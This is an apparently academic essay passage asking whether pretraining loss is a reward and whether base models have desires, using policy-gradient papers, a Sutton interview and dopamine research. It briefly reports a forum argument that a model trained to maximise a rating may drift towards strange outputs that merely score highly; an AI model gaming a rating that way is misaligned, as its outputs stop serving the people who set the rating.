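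Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, remove the difference in size between the two updates by setting the reward for the right token to 1 divided by its probability. "Ink", with a probability of 0.1, then gets a reward of 10, and the average update exactly equals the pretraining update. On this basis they interpret cross-entropy as a policy gradient with episodes one token long. They also pretrained models on 500 billion tokens while varying the reward implicit in the loss. The models that got extra reward for the right token, and so made more confident predictions, did better in later reinforcement learning.

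The equivalence holds, so it rules out the quick argument that the loss isn't a reward because the two kinds of training push a model in different directions on a given word of a given text. On average, they push it in the same direction.

### Where the two kinds of training part

The agreement holds for one token in one place. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the two methods differ across many places. Training with a reward of 1 or 0 maximises the probability of success, p, while pretraining maximises the logarithm of p, so the pretraining gradient is the reward gradient divided by p. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.001 in another. Pretraining raises the right token's score in the two places by amounts proportional to 0.5 and 0.999. With the reward, the amounts are proportional to 0.25 and 0.001, so the score that pretraining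 raises most barely changes.

A bigger difference appears when the same words can continue in different ways. Suppose that in the training text "She spilled red" is followed by "wine" with probability 0.7 and "ink" with probability 0.3. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has the lowest possible loss, and its updates average out to zero. Under the reward of 1 or 0, this model averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but a model that always chose "wine" would average 0.7. Reward training would therefore push the model away from the correct prediction until it never wrote "ink".

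*Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction* (2018) describes an older and more general version of this contrast. Maximum likelihood (the principle behind pretraining) and a form of policy gradient that also encourages randomness both minimise a distance between two probability distributions, but measure it in opposite directions. Roughly, likelihood training penalises a model for leaving out what the text contains, while reward training penalises it for producing outputs that get low reward.

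Rewarding each hit with 1/p leads training to the correct forecast, as would discarding every miss and averaging over only the hits. A correct "ink" would receive 3.33 and a correct "wine" only 1.43, which makes up for "ink" being right less often. This is a strange sort of reward, though, because setting it requires knowing how likely the learner was to choose the token.

Even where the averages match exactly, the two processes differ in individual cases. On the reward theory, the cause of each change in the system matters. In the game, the change depends on which token the model drew, whereas in pretraining the model draws no token and the text alone determines which one is correct.

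The same log-probability can serve as both a loss and a reward in one training step. In *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model decides where to divide a text into tokens and then predicts the text. The log-probability it gives the right text trains the predicting part by ordinary differentiation, as in pretraining. The dividing part has only the result of its choices to learn from, so the log-probability serves as its reward, multiplying the update for the boundaries the model drew. Whether a log-probability is a loss or a reward therefore depends on how it is used.

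### The paid forecaster

The best case for calling prediction loss a reward treats the model as a forecaster, whether or not it draws any tokens. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, much as a weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. People who want good forecasts can pay for them by a scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. That logarithm is the prediction loss with its sign flipped.

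The rule suits the purpose because a forecaster expects the highest score when she reports the probability she believes. If she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely and says so, she expects a score of −0.611, compared with −0.765 if she exaggerates to 90 per cent and −0.693 if she hedges at 50 per cent. In pretraining, the same rule gives a base model's forecast at every token a single score that depends on what it forecast, and training changes the model in whatever way raises that score. The rule also solves the problem with "wine" and "ink", since the best forecast under it is 0.7 and 0.3. Described this way, pretraining passes both the scoring test and the dependence test.

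However, the training update uses the right answer and never the score. The loss of 2.303 doesn't appear in the update of −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9. An engineer could add 5 to every loss without changing training. In the drawing game, adding 5 to every reward would change the effect of each draw. Even a wrong "wine" would make "wine" more likely, although the average effect would stay the same. Engineers watch the loss to see whether training is going well, but the learning depends on the slope of the loss, which comes from the right answer.

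A defender of the forecaster can reply that her score would also reveal the answer. If she knows the rule and remembers her forecast, she can tell from a score of −2.303 that the answer was "ink", because she gave nothing else a probability of 0.1. A critic should concede that this rule blurs the line between scoring an output and correcting it. But the training program starts with the answer instead of working it out from the score, and calculating the score is optional.

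Pretraining also never tests a forecast other than the one the current weights produce, whereas a human forecaster might trust her barometer more for a month and see whether she earns more. Pretraining doesn't need such trials because calculus already shows which small changes to the weights would have improved the forecast. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* makes much the same point when it describes reinforcement learning as a "workaround" for cases where random sampling prevents this calculation.

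This objection should persuade people who define reward by reinforcement learning, but it gives a reward theorist little reason to agree with them. In *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026), a model plays tokens as moves, and a language model's cross-entropy on some text serves as the reward. The language model computes this reward smoothly, so its gradient gives an estimate of what every other token would have scored. It would be odd to say that the reward for the token played stops being a reward because the learner can also estimate the scores of the others. Trial and error also matters less to Schroeder than to computer scientists, since the mouse with the cheese tried nothing.

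The most intuitive objection is that a payment rewards a forecaster only because she wants money. If the client paid her in a currency that no shop accepted, her scores would be the same but she would have no reason to improve. Pretraining also has a scoring rule but, as far as anyone knows, nobody who cares about the score. Comparing pretraining to paying a forecaster therefore seems to assume the desire that the comparison was supposed to establish.

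On the reward theory, to want money is to be organised so that getting money sets off a learning signal. In a paid forecaster, this depends on representation, since she sees the payment in her bank account and seeing it sets off the signal. A base model's training always follows its score, but the model doesn't fit the description of a forecaster who cares only about being paid, because the training program calculates the loss outside the model and changes the weights without any part of the model representing the loss.

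However, RLHF has the same gap, since a separate reward model produces the score. The objection about money may therefore show that pretraining gives a model no desires, but it can't show that pretraining differs from RLHF. If RLHF involves reward, as nearly everyone agrees, the case against calling prediction loss a reward has to rest on the first objection. An RLHF update uses only a score, while a pretraining update uses the correct next token and ignores the score. For this reason, I think prediction loss isn't a reward in the sense used in the study of learning. Someone who counts any training signal as a reward can disagree, but would then have to say that AlexNet is rewarded for classifying images correctly.

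### "Rewarded, essentially"

Goldstein and Levinstein say that pretraining "essentially" rewards good predictions while discussing why someone might doubt that language models represent the world. Their point is that pretraining exerts no direct pressure towards truth, only towards plausible continuations, and that later training adds "other rewards". By reward they seem to mean any pressure that training exerts, and nothing in the passage depends on a narrower sense.

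Butlin denies agency to the same kind of model, and the novel illustrates his point that the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs. Even if the model gives "wine" the highest probability, the next thing it reads is still "She spilled red ink", because the training text is fixed. Pretraining therefore can't teach the model to choose a word for what it makes possible later in the sentence, though this ability would be useful when people use the model to write. Butlin allows that a model might learn to look ahead at the words that could follow, but he says this still wouldn't be agency if the model did it only to predict the next word better.

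Butlin's argument from inputs is about agency, so it doesn't settle whether the loss is a reward. The drawing game is a bandit problem, so the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs there either, yet the game clearly gives rewards. His other reason, that the feedback in pretraining specifies the correct output, does count against calling the loss a reward, and it agrees with the first objection to the paid forecaster. Goldstein and Levinstein can accept all of this if by "essentially" they mean "loosely speaking".

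Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, took a harder line in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*). When Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." Patel later said that pretraining is "very short-horizon RL" because, early in training, a model guesses a token and turns out to be wrong, a bit like a child trying to say a word. Sutton replied that the model learns from training data, and that in normal life nobody supplies data about what one should do.

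Patel's comparison fits the drawing game better than pretraining, because the child says one word and hears it come out wrong, while the base model doesn't pick a word. Sutton requires a goal to change the world, but the reward theory doesn't require this of a desire. The Weather Watchers can want sunshine without being able to bring it about. If Sutton is right, base models lack goals in his sense, but whether they have desires is still an open question.

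He also switches between two descriptions of the token. At one point it is what the model should say, which makes pretraining a kind of imitation, and he holds that no basic process of animal learning works by imitation. At another point tokens "come at you" and the model merely predicts them. He says prediction is a basic process in animals, but he lists it separately from trial-and-error control. The model does not learn from reward under either description.

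In the online discussion *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, one commenter points out that you can drop the reward term, keep only the minimising of prediction error, and still get intelligent systems that learn powerful abstractions. If so, the abilities of base models aren't evidence that anything rewarded them. Sutton had relied on John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Another contribution quotes McCarthy, who added that the goals needn't be the agent's own, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. Accurate prediction could therefore be the purpose of pretraining and still be only the engineers' goal.

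### Putting rewards into pretraining

In 2025, several groups proposed using reinforcement learning in pretraining, and their methods show what has to change before a model is clearly rewarded for its predictions.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, built something close to the drawing game. Their model reads part of a text, writes out its reasoning and then predicts what comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each place in the text, and GRPO compares their rewards. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of being right, all eight would miss about 43 per cent of the time, and the model would then learn nothing from that place. The group used a small second model to filter out easily predicted tokens and train on the harder ones.

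The starting model had 14 billion weights and had already learned to reason. On the hardest tokens in a set of held-out mathematics texts, it predicted 20.4 per cent correctly when it answered directly and only 1.4 per cent when it had to reason first. After reinforcement pre-training, it predicted 23.8 per cent correctly when it reasoned first. Dong and colleagues also gave a copy of the starting model more ordinary next-token training on the texts used for reinforcement pre-training. The copy's score on a separate set of questions with checkable answers fell from 51.2 to 10.7, while the rewarded model scored 56.3. The same texts and right answers thus raised the score with one kind of training and lowered it with the other. Part of the gap probably arose because the rewarded model practised reasoning throughout, while the copy practised only continuing plain text.

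*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to rewarding a model for predicting well. The model writes a short thought before predicting the next token of a text. Its reward is the log probability it gives the correct token after the thought, minus the log probability given by a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If the correct token is "ink" and the copy gives it a probability of 0.1, a thought about contracts that raises this to 0.4 gets a reward of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. A thought that lowers it to 0.05 gets −0.69. Training then compares several thoughts at the same point in the text, much as GRPO compares answers.

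The formula contains the same logarithmic score as ordinary pretraining, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues treat it as a fixed number and don't differentiate through it. They leave out the usual next-token loss and update the model only on the tokens of the thought. The text contains the right next word but not the right thought, so the model has to produce thoughts and find out which ones help. In this method the model is rewarded for predicting well, and the reward strengthens its thinking. The method raised the average score of a base model with 1.7 billion weights on eight mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9.

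RLP also narrows the gap over representation, because the network that writes the thoughts supplies half of the reward through its own probabilities. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) goes a little further. The model continues a text for several tokens, and the reward depends on how similar the network's final-layer states for its own continuation are to those for the real one. In both methods, though, the training program, not the model, makes the comparison and uses it to change the weights.

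Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want to replace next-token pretraining with reward. They trained programs to play Go on a small 9-by-9 board. A program that learned only from reward won every game against one that had only imitated expert players. Against programs that imitated experts first and then learned from reward, it won 66 per cent of games when the reward training was loosely tied to the imitation and 92 per cent when it was tightly tied. So learning from examples can have effects that later reward doesn't remove, at least when the training method keeps the program close to what it learned by imitation.

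For language, though, Han and colleagues admit that training from scratch by reward alone remains very challenging, and they put the vocabulary at around 40,000 tokens. A model guessing blindly, as in the AlexNet example, would need about 40,000 draws on average to hit the right next token once. This helps explain why both 2025 language methods start from a model that has already had ordinary pretraining.

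Training with reward can still help a model learn what it did not learn from next-token prediction. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports a test in which small models had to say whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. When the training data contained few long, worked-out demonstrations, models trained only on next-token prediction failed on new strings. Models then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for a correct final token, did clearly better.

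### What would a base model want?

Suppose someone still counts prediction loss as a reward. The reward theory then needs an object of desire, P.

If next-token prediction loss is a reward for something, it can't be a reward for the next word being "ink". Training raises the probability of "ink" in this sentence and "wine" in another, depending on which word comes next. If the text is a record of coin tosses, a head moves the forecast towards heads and a tail moves it towards tails, but neither result is better than the other. A mouse that gets no cheese has done worse than a mouse that gets some. No next word is a worse outcome in that way, because the loss measures how well the forecast matched the word.

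The natural candidate for what a base model wants is therefore that its forecast be accurate. If so, all base models want the same thing. A model trained on cookery books and one trained on war propaganda would differ only in what they knew. A base model that gives good advice about a wine stain would want its prediction to match the actual text, not the tablecloth to be clean. When someone uses the model to write new advice, there is no actual text to match, so the desire could be satisfied during training but almost never afterwards.

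It is also unclear whether the model represents its own accuracy in the way the theory requires. When the model reads "ink", it has the information to register that it had expected "wine", and perhaps some part of it does. But pretraining doesn't use any such state to decide how the weights should change. The model would constitute accuracy as a reward only if its own registering of good and bad forecasts drove the learning.

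Pretraining has never strengthened a preference for easily predicted text, because a base model never chooses what it reads. This counts against another proposal, that the model wants text to be easy to predict. A forecaster paid by the logarithmic rule does have a choice, and she might well move to a desert, where she could predict sunshine every day. The model's writing doesn't suggest such a preference either. If its forecast is correct and it draws tokens according to its own probabilities, it will write "ink" three times in ten, even though sticking to "wine" would make its text more predictable. If developers did reward a model for writing predictable text, it would probably learn to repeat itself.

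Some people think that base models have goals of another kind. A commenter on a post by gwern argues that a model trained by maximum likelihood on existing text is less goal-directed than one trained by reinforcing its own samples, but "still somewhat goal directed", because predicting people who pursue goals involves simulating the pursuit. If a base model is given the opening of a creditor's letter, for instance, it will probably go on to demand payment. Any goal in that letter comes from creditors and how they write, and calling the loss a reward wouldn't help explain it. If the real letter ended with the creditor forgiving the debt, a model that had predicted that would have a lower loss.

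## Do prediction errors in the brain count as reward?

A base model learns from the difference between its prediction and the text. Animals also learn from differences between what they expected and what happened. One of these is the reward prediction error, which is central to the reward theory. Neuroscientists have found other prediction errors in the same dopamine system. If learning from those also amounts to desire, it is harder to deny that pretraining does.

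### One sound, two errors

Suppose a rat has learned that a tone comes before food worth 4 units to it, and one day the food is worth 6. The reward prediction error is a single number, +2.

Now suppose the portion stays the same but the flavour varies. After the tone, the rat has had chocolate milk eight times out of ten and vanilla milk the other two, and it likes them equally. Today it gets vanilla. The reward prediction error is 0, because the milk is worth exactly what the rat expected. But the rat mostly expected chocolate, and neuroscientists call the mismatch between what it expected and what it got a *sensory prediction error*. This error has one number for each possible outcome. With forecasts of 0.8 for chocolate and 0.2 for vanilla, the numbers are 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 and 1 − 0.2 = +0.8. Learning from them makes the rat expect vanilla a little more next time, but they don't measure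 how much it likes either flavour.

A reward error can also occur without a sensory error. A rat that has just eaten its fill may get the ten pellets it expected but find them worth less than usual.

Pretraining uses the same subtraction as the example with the two flavours. The base model's update for "She spilled red ink" was the right answer minus the forecast, so its error resembles a sensory prediction error, with words in place of flavours. Which of the two errors dopamine signals matters for the reward theory.

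### The match with reward

Pober reports that Schroeder claimed to use "reward" in the same technical sense as Schultz and colleagues did in 1992, so their recordings bear on his theory. In the best-known comparison of such recordings with a learning algorithm, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) used temporal-difference learning, the family of algorithms that includes Q-learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 per cent of the cells in these macaque experiments matched the algorithm. Those cells behaved like the ones in the 1992 lever experiment, and they also fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive.

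Dopamine firing also matches prediction error in size and timing. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the response grows with the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and when a reward comes late, firing falls at the usual time and rises when the reward arrives. The match is weaker when the outcome is worse than expected, because a cell's firing rate can't fall below zero.

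Evidence that dopamine causes the learning came from an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats. A rat that already knows that a tone means food learns little about a light added to the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine cells in this kind of situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Other experimenters silenced the cells, which had the effect of a disappointing reward.

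Between a fifth and almost half of the dopamine cells recorded in 1997 did not fit the reward-error pattern. Later work found that dopamine cells with different targets in the brain behave differently, and the activity of many looks nothing like reward errors. The pattern is clearest in the cells that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Dudhabhate and Costa note that even there, the signal fits simple reward models mostly when such a model could solve the task.

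### Surprise without reward

In a 2017 experiment at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), rats sometimes got more or less food than they expected, and sometimes a different flavour of equal value. Dopamine cells responded to both changes. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* reports such responses in humans as well as rats. NIDA's *hot off the press january 2018* (2018) described errors about value as "a special case of a more general error signal".

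A defender of the reward reading can reply that a change of flavour may itself be slightly rewarding. Some theorists explain dopamine's response to novelty in the same way. This reply is harder to support when there is no food.

In sensory preconditioning, a rat first hears a tone followed by a clicker, and nothing else happens. Later the clicker comes before food, without the tone. Finally the rat hears the tone alone and looks for food, although food has never followed the tone. Before either sound was paired with food, the rat must have learned that the tone leads to the clicker.

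In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release in two parts of the striatum while rats went through this procedure. In the first stage, release tracked the rats' errors in predicting the neutral cues. Once food was introduced, release tracked errors in predicting reward. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* offers an explanation based only on reward, in which dopamine cells respond to the tone at the end because the tone leads, through the clicker, to a prediction of food. This explains the last stage well but not the first, when there was no food to predict.

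Dopamine also seems to cause this kind of learning. Experimenters taught rats that one cue led to another, then presented a new cue together with the first. The new cue would normally be blocked, like Kamin's added light. But when the experimenters briefly activated the rats' dopamine cells as the predicted cue began, the rats learned what the new cue led to. After the predicted cue had been paired with sugar pellets, they went to the food cup when they heard the new cue. When the experimenters silenced the cells instead, the rats learned less about which cue followed which.

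Dudhabhate and Costa count findings of this sort among the strongest challenges to the idea that dopamine signals only reward errors, and they think the two may be impossible to reconcile. Still, they argue that the errors are richer than researchers had thought, not that the reward findings were mistaken. Costa also led the 2025 recordings, so he is a party to the dispute.

The clicker is an awkward case for the reward theory. If every event that triggered a dopamine error became a reward, the rat would want the clicker to sound for its own sake from the first time the sound surprised it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the rat cares whether the clicker sounds, and an event can be surprising without being welcome.

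### Repetition without value

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports another kind of prediction error. Mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and poked their noses into a port on the left or the right, earning a reward if they chose correctly. The researchers recorded dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and in the tail of the striatum, further back.

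In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with reward and dipped without it. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when a mouse moved towards the side of its body opposite the recording site. Greenstreet and colleagues concluded that the tail signals an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's situation predicted it. Reward isn't part of the calculation. If a mouse goes left 70 per cent of the time on hearing high tones, then going left produces an error of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Once it goes left 95 per cent of the time, the error is only 0.05.

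Several results support this interpretation. The tail's response shrank as the mice learned the task, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. It changed little when the reward was larger or smaller than usual. When the researchers artificially released dopamine in the tail as a mouse made its choice, the mouse became more likely over the session to make that choice again. Yet mice neither preferred nor avoided places where they received this stimulation. Mice without these dopamine cells learned more slowly and never performed as well as other mice.

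In the group's computer model, a learner with only action errors never learned the task, because it started with random choices and kept repeating them. A learner with only reward errors did learn, and one with both learned faster. Greenstreet and colleagues propose that animals find the right action through reward and then store it as a habit through repetition. Other laboratories have reported that dopamine in the same region responds to threats such as puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw threat responses in the same mice, and suggest that a separate group of cells may produce them.

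The action error has the same form as the pretraining error, with the animal's own last action in place of the next word. It also bears on the case of Radioman, who on Arpaly and Schroeder's view has no desire because he has no reward signal. Action errors alone could produce a disposition like his, if he had once turned on radios for some forgotten purpose and kept repeating the movement. This learning would involve dopamine but still not give him a desire. To keep their verdict on Radioman, Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that this dopamine signal is not a reward signal.

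### Is it a reward error at all?

The findings so far suggest that dopamine signals other prediction errors as well as reward prediction errors. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) made the more radical claim that dopamine release doesn't signal reward prediction errors even in the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence for them was best.

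In Jeong and colleagues' model, an animal that gets food looks back and works out what came before it. Suppose a tone sounds ten times and one portion of food follows each time. The animal then gets thirty more portions without the tone. Food still follows every tone, but when the animal looks back, it finds that the tone came before only 10 of the 40 portions, or 25 per cent, so the tone now looks much less like the cause of food. Jeong and colleagues propose that dopamine signals whether an event's cause is worth learning.

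They designed eleven tests on which the two theories disagreed, and measured dopamine in mice with a fluorescent sensor. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Under the reward-error theory, the first drops should produce the biggest response, since the mice don't expect them, and the response should then fall slightly. Instead, it rose in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they hadn't needed time to discover that sugar was good.

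Another test lengthened the delay between a sound and the sugar from 3 seconds to 9. A later reward should be worth less when the sound plays, so the dopamine response to the sound should shrink. The mice learned the new delay and licked later, but the dopamine response didn't change significantly. In a third test, one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar, and the researchers suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the sugar. Under standard reward-error learning, these mice should have learned nothing, but all of them learned.

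Jeong and colleagues admit that they couldn't rule out every version of the rival theory. Its predictions depend on how the animal divides time into situations, or "states", and theorists can choose these states freely. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, also pointed out that the group had considered only relatively simple variants.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, then tested the backward-looking model directly by giving mice extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the original cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. The original cue comes before the same small share of the rewards in both cases, so the backward-looking model has trouble explaining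 the difference. A temporal-difference model can explain it if it suitably represents the waiting time between trials.

The causal model can be defended here too. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that mice may come to treat two cues as alike if both lead to the same reward. Every announced reward would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would protect the link between the original cue and the reward. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports a finding that also favours the causal model. Mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, so the total time needed for learning stayed the same even when the number of rewards varied twentyfold. The paper argues that at least one extension of temporal-difference learning can't explain this.

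The dispute is still open, and the reward theory could survive most of its possible outcomes. The most dangerous outcome for the theory comes from a remark by Jeong and colleagues that punishments, like rewards, are events whose causes an animal needs to learn. If dopamine marks events as important rather than good, it would respond to a shock in the same kind of way as to sugar, and a theory that infers desires from the signal would imply that the mouse wants shocks. Pober explains that Arpaly and Schroeder place aversions in a separate punishment system, but this solves the problem only if the two systems are separate. Pober replies to Jeong and colleagues that nobody has challenged the idea that the brain processes and predicts reward values somewhere. This reply protects the theory only if desire belongs to whatever processes reward, wherever it is in the brain.

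### A teacher in the cerebellum

Even on the standard view, some learning in the brain doesn't involve reward. In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) learn from reward, the cerebellum learns by supervision, and the cortex learns the structure of its input without a reward or a teacher.

Suppose a woman puts on glasses that shift everything she sees to the right. She reaches for a cup and her hand lands five centimetres to the right of it. A reward signal would show only that the reach had failed. The cerebellum gets an error with a direction, like the archer's second coach calling out "two degrees left", so it can correct the next reach to the left. After some practice she picks up the cup without thinking. Dudhabhate and Costa also distinguish errors in controlling movement from errors in learning what one's actions lead to.

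Doya's division was too neat, and later experiments have found reward-related activity in the cerebellum as well. But the cerebellum can correct movements without reward. The woman wants the cup, or the tea in it. Though her cerebellum reduces the error every time she reaches, few people would say it wants her hand to land where she aims it. If a reward theorist agrees, then learning from errors isn't enough for desire, and a base model's learning looks more like the cerebellum's than like the learning of dopamine cells in the nucleus accumbens.

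### Could wanting be a kind of predicting?

Some theorists draw the opposite lesson, that all motivation comes down to reducing prediction error. On their view, a brain can reduce an error either by changing the prediction to fit the world, as the rat did with the vanilla milk, or by acting to make the world fit the prediction. A thirsty man, for example, falsely predicts the feel of water in his throat, then makes the prediction true by drinking. In 2009 Karl Friston and colleagues simulated a car in a valley that had to roll backwards to gather enough speed to climb to a target. The car reached the target without a reward signal, because its model predicted that it would get there and it acted to make that prediction true.

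The philosopher Andy Clark is a leading defender of the claim that reducing prediction error is a general goal of neural systems. If he is right, reward is one more thing that brains predict, and it would be arbitrary not to count prediction loss as reward. *What is to be Done?*, a paper on why it is hard to do without reward, finds some support for Clark in the dopamine system. The brain values possible eye movements by predicting their rewards, and it uses errors to update these predictions. But these errors are differences between the reward experienced and the reward expected, so they can't replace reward.

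The standard objection is that an animal that cared only about predicting well should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since it would never be surprised again. Colin Klein argued in 2018 that this "dark room" problem is serious, and that the solutions available within predictive theories either don't fit the evidence or require impractical amounts of computation. Defenders reply that animals like us expect food, warmth and company, so a dark room would violate our expectations more and more as we got hungry.

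This reply gives some predictions a special status. The thirsty man predicts water just as strongly after finding the first tap dry, whereas a dry week would weaken his forecast of rain. A prediction that persists despite the evidence and drives him to act until it comes true does what a desire does, and calling it a prediction doesn't remove the distinction between wanting and expecting.

In pretraining, a base model's predictions all change to fit the text, because the text is fixed and training moves the predictions towards it. They are more like desires when the model writes, because it chooses words according to its own forecast and so tends to make the forecast true. But if someone replaces a word it has written, the model forecasts what would follow the new word, and pretraining gives it no general tendency to get back to the old one. So even if desires are predictions, training a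 model to predict isn't enough to give it desires.

### Function or dopamine?

Reward theorists have to decide what to identify desire with. Pober describes the reward system both by its function, learning from the difference between received and expected reward, and by the dopamine circuit that performs this function in mammals. Both descriptions implied the same desires as long as dopamine seemed to signal only errors in predicting reward.

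If the theorist defines reward by its function, the tail of the striatum produces no reward signal, because its response doesn't depend on the outcome. Surprise at a clicker and the cerebellum's correction of a reach don't count either. Nor does prediction loss, since no next word is a worse outcome than another. This makes the theory less simple, because part of the dopamine system would have nothing to do with desire. But desire wouldn't be a mixed kind like jade, because the word "dopamine" would cover several things and desire could still match one of them.

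Alternatively, we could identify desire with everything the dopamine system does. Arpaly and Schroeder's method allows this, since it lets science settle what desire is. If scientists found that the system signals prediction errors of every sort, then desire might be learning from all of them, and a base model would have plenty of desire. But then the rat would want the clicker, and Radioman would want the radios on if his habit came from action errors.

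A language model has no dopamine, so a theorist who credits a base model with desires also has to say that the kind of calculation matters and not the chemical. The cerebellum doesn't need dopamine for that kind of calculation either. Anyone who credits a base model with desires because it learns from its prediction errors should therefore credit the woman with the cup with an extra desire, her cerebellum's desire for her hand to land where she aimed it.

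## When does training on example answers become reward learning?

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but even if pretraining involves no reward, fine-tuning may. Whether it does depends on how the training answers were produced and selected. Suppose an engineer writes a program that takes a prompt and an answer and changes a model's weights to make that answer more probable. She can run it on stain-removal advice from a dry cleaner, on advice copied from a stronger model, or on advice that the model being trained wrote and that worked when someone tried it on a tablecloth. The program does the same arithmetic in all three cases, so you can't tell from the loss function alone whether the model is learning from reward.

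Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, note that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained writes the outputs. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe the policy gradient as the gradient of imitation learning "weighted by reward". Benhamou (2019), in *Similarities between policy gradient methods in Reinforcement learning and supervised learning*, ran a small experiment that swapped labels and rewards between reinforcement and supervised learning.

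### Answers written by people

In the ordinary case, people write the example answers, and *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes training on them as imitating expert demonstrations. If a dry cleaner's answer says to blot a stain, training raises the probability of "blot" whether the model would have said "blot" or "rub". The signal specifies the right output and does not depend on the model's own choice, so it fails the scoring and dependence tests for the same reasons as pretraining.

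Training on example answers can still involve scores. A developer might collect 1,000 answers from dry cleaners, have a rater score them and train the model on the best 200. These scores affect what the model learns, but they rate the dry cleaners' answers, so they don't depend on what the model writes.

Reward-weighted regression gives each example a weight instead of keeping or discarding it. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal proposed it in 2007 for controlling robots, and *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* applies it to text. A program scores each piece of training text for qualities such as toxicity, and the score determines how much that text affects the model. A comment with a weight of 3 counts three times as much in training as a comment with a weight of 1. The paper also tests "unlikelihood" training, which lowers the probability of badly scored text so that the model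 learns from bad examples too.

Training on example answers can become reinforcement learning in small steps. The teaching notes *Behavior cloning to score-based policy gradient* start with imitation of good demonstrations, add bad demonstrations that training makes less likely, and then replace "good" and "bad" with numerical rewards. The result has the form of the standard policy gradient, but that form doesn't specify who produced the demonstrations. When a robot weights its own movements by how well they worked, the score depends on what the robot did, whereas a language model trained on other people's weighted comments learns from an evaluation of what somebody else wrote. Eysenbach and colleagues say that good data for reinforcement learning should, among other things, be at least somewhat representative of the learner's own policy, which strangers' comments need not be.

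A return-conditioned sequence model instead uses the score as part of its input. Suppose people play the Atari game Breakout, and one game ends with 30 points and another with 300. The training program puts the final score at the start of each record, and the model learns to predict the moves that follow. After training, a user who wants good play starts a new record with "300". The score doesn't multiply the update, so the poor game changes the weights as much as the good one does. The reward theory requires a signal that strengthens good moves and weakens bad ones, and this training has none.

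*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes a version that plays the game itself and generates new records, so its own behaviour affects what it learns. It may find out how to reach scores that no human player reached, but it is still learning which moves go with which scores. The forum discussion *There's a potential failure mode where RL is necessary* contains an argument that the difference between this and maximising a rating matters for safety. A model that has learned to tell good behaviour from bad can produce a typical example of good behaviour, while a model trained to maximise a rating may drift towards strange outputs that happen to get the highest rating.

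### Answers copied from another model

Developers often take their examples from a stronger model, called the teacher, in a process called distillation. In its older form, the student model trains on a fixed set of answers that the teacher wrote in advance. The Instruct versions of Olmo 3, for example, trained partly on answers from OpenAI's models.

The update is the same as with the dry cleaner's answer. The teacher may write "blot" because a reward model once scored its answers, but the student's training program has no access to that score and would treat the same sentence from a person identically. Copying therefore fails the scoring and dependence tests even when reinforcement learning produced everything the student copies. Copying may still pass on something else, which is discussed after the case of a model that copies itself.

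### The model's own answers, checked

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to an arithmetic problem, and a program compares their final numbers with the known answer and finds two correct. An engineer deletes the other six and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the two correct ones.

For each solution, there is a direction to change the weights that would make it more probable. Fine-tuning averages the directions for the two correct solutions, g₁ and g₂, which gives (g₁ + g₂)/2. A policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one multiplies each of the eight directions by its reward and averages the results, which gives (g₁ + g₂)/8. The two updates point the same way, but the first is four times as large, so fine-tuning with a quarter of the step size would produce the same weights as the policy gradient.

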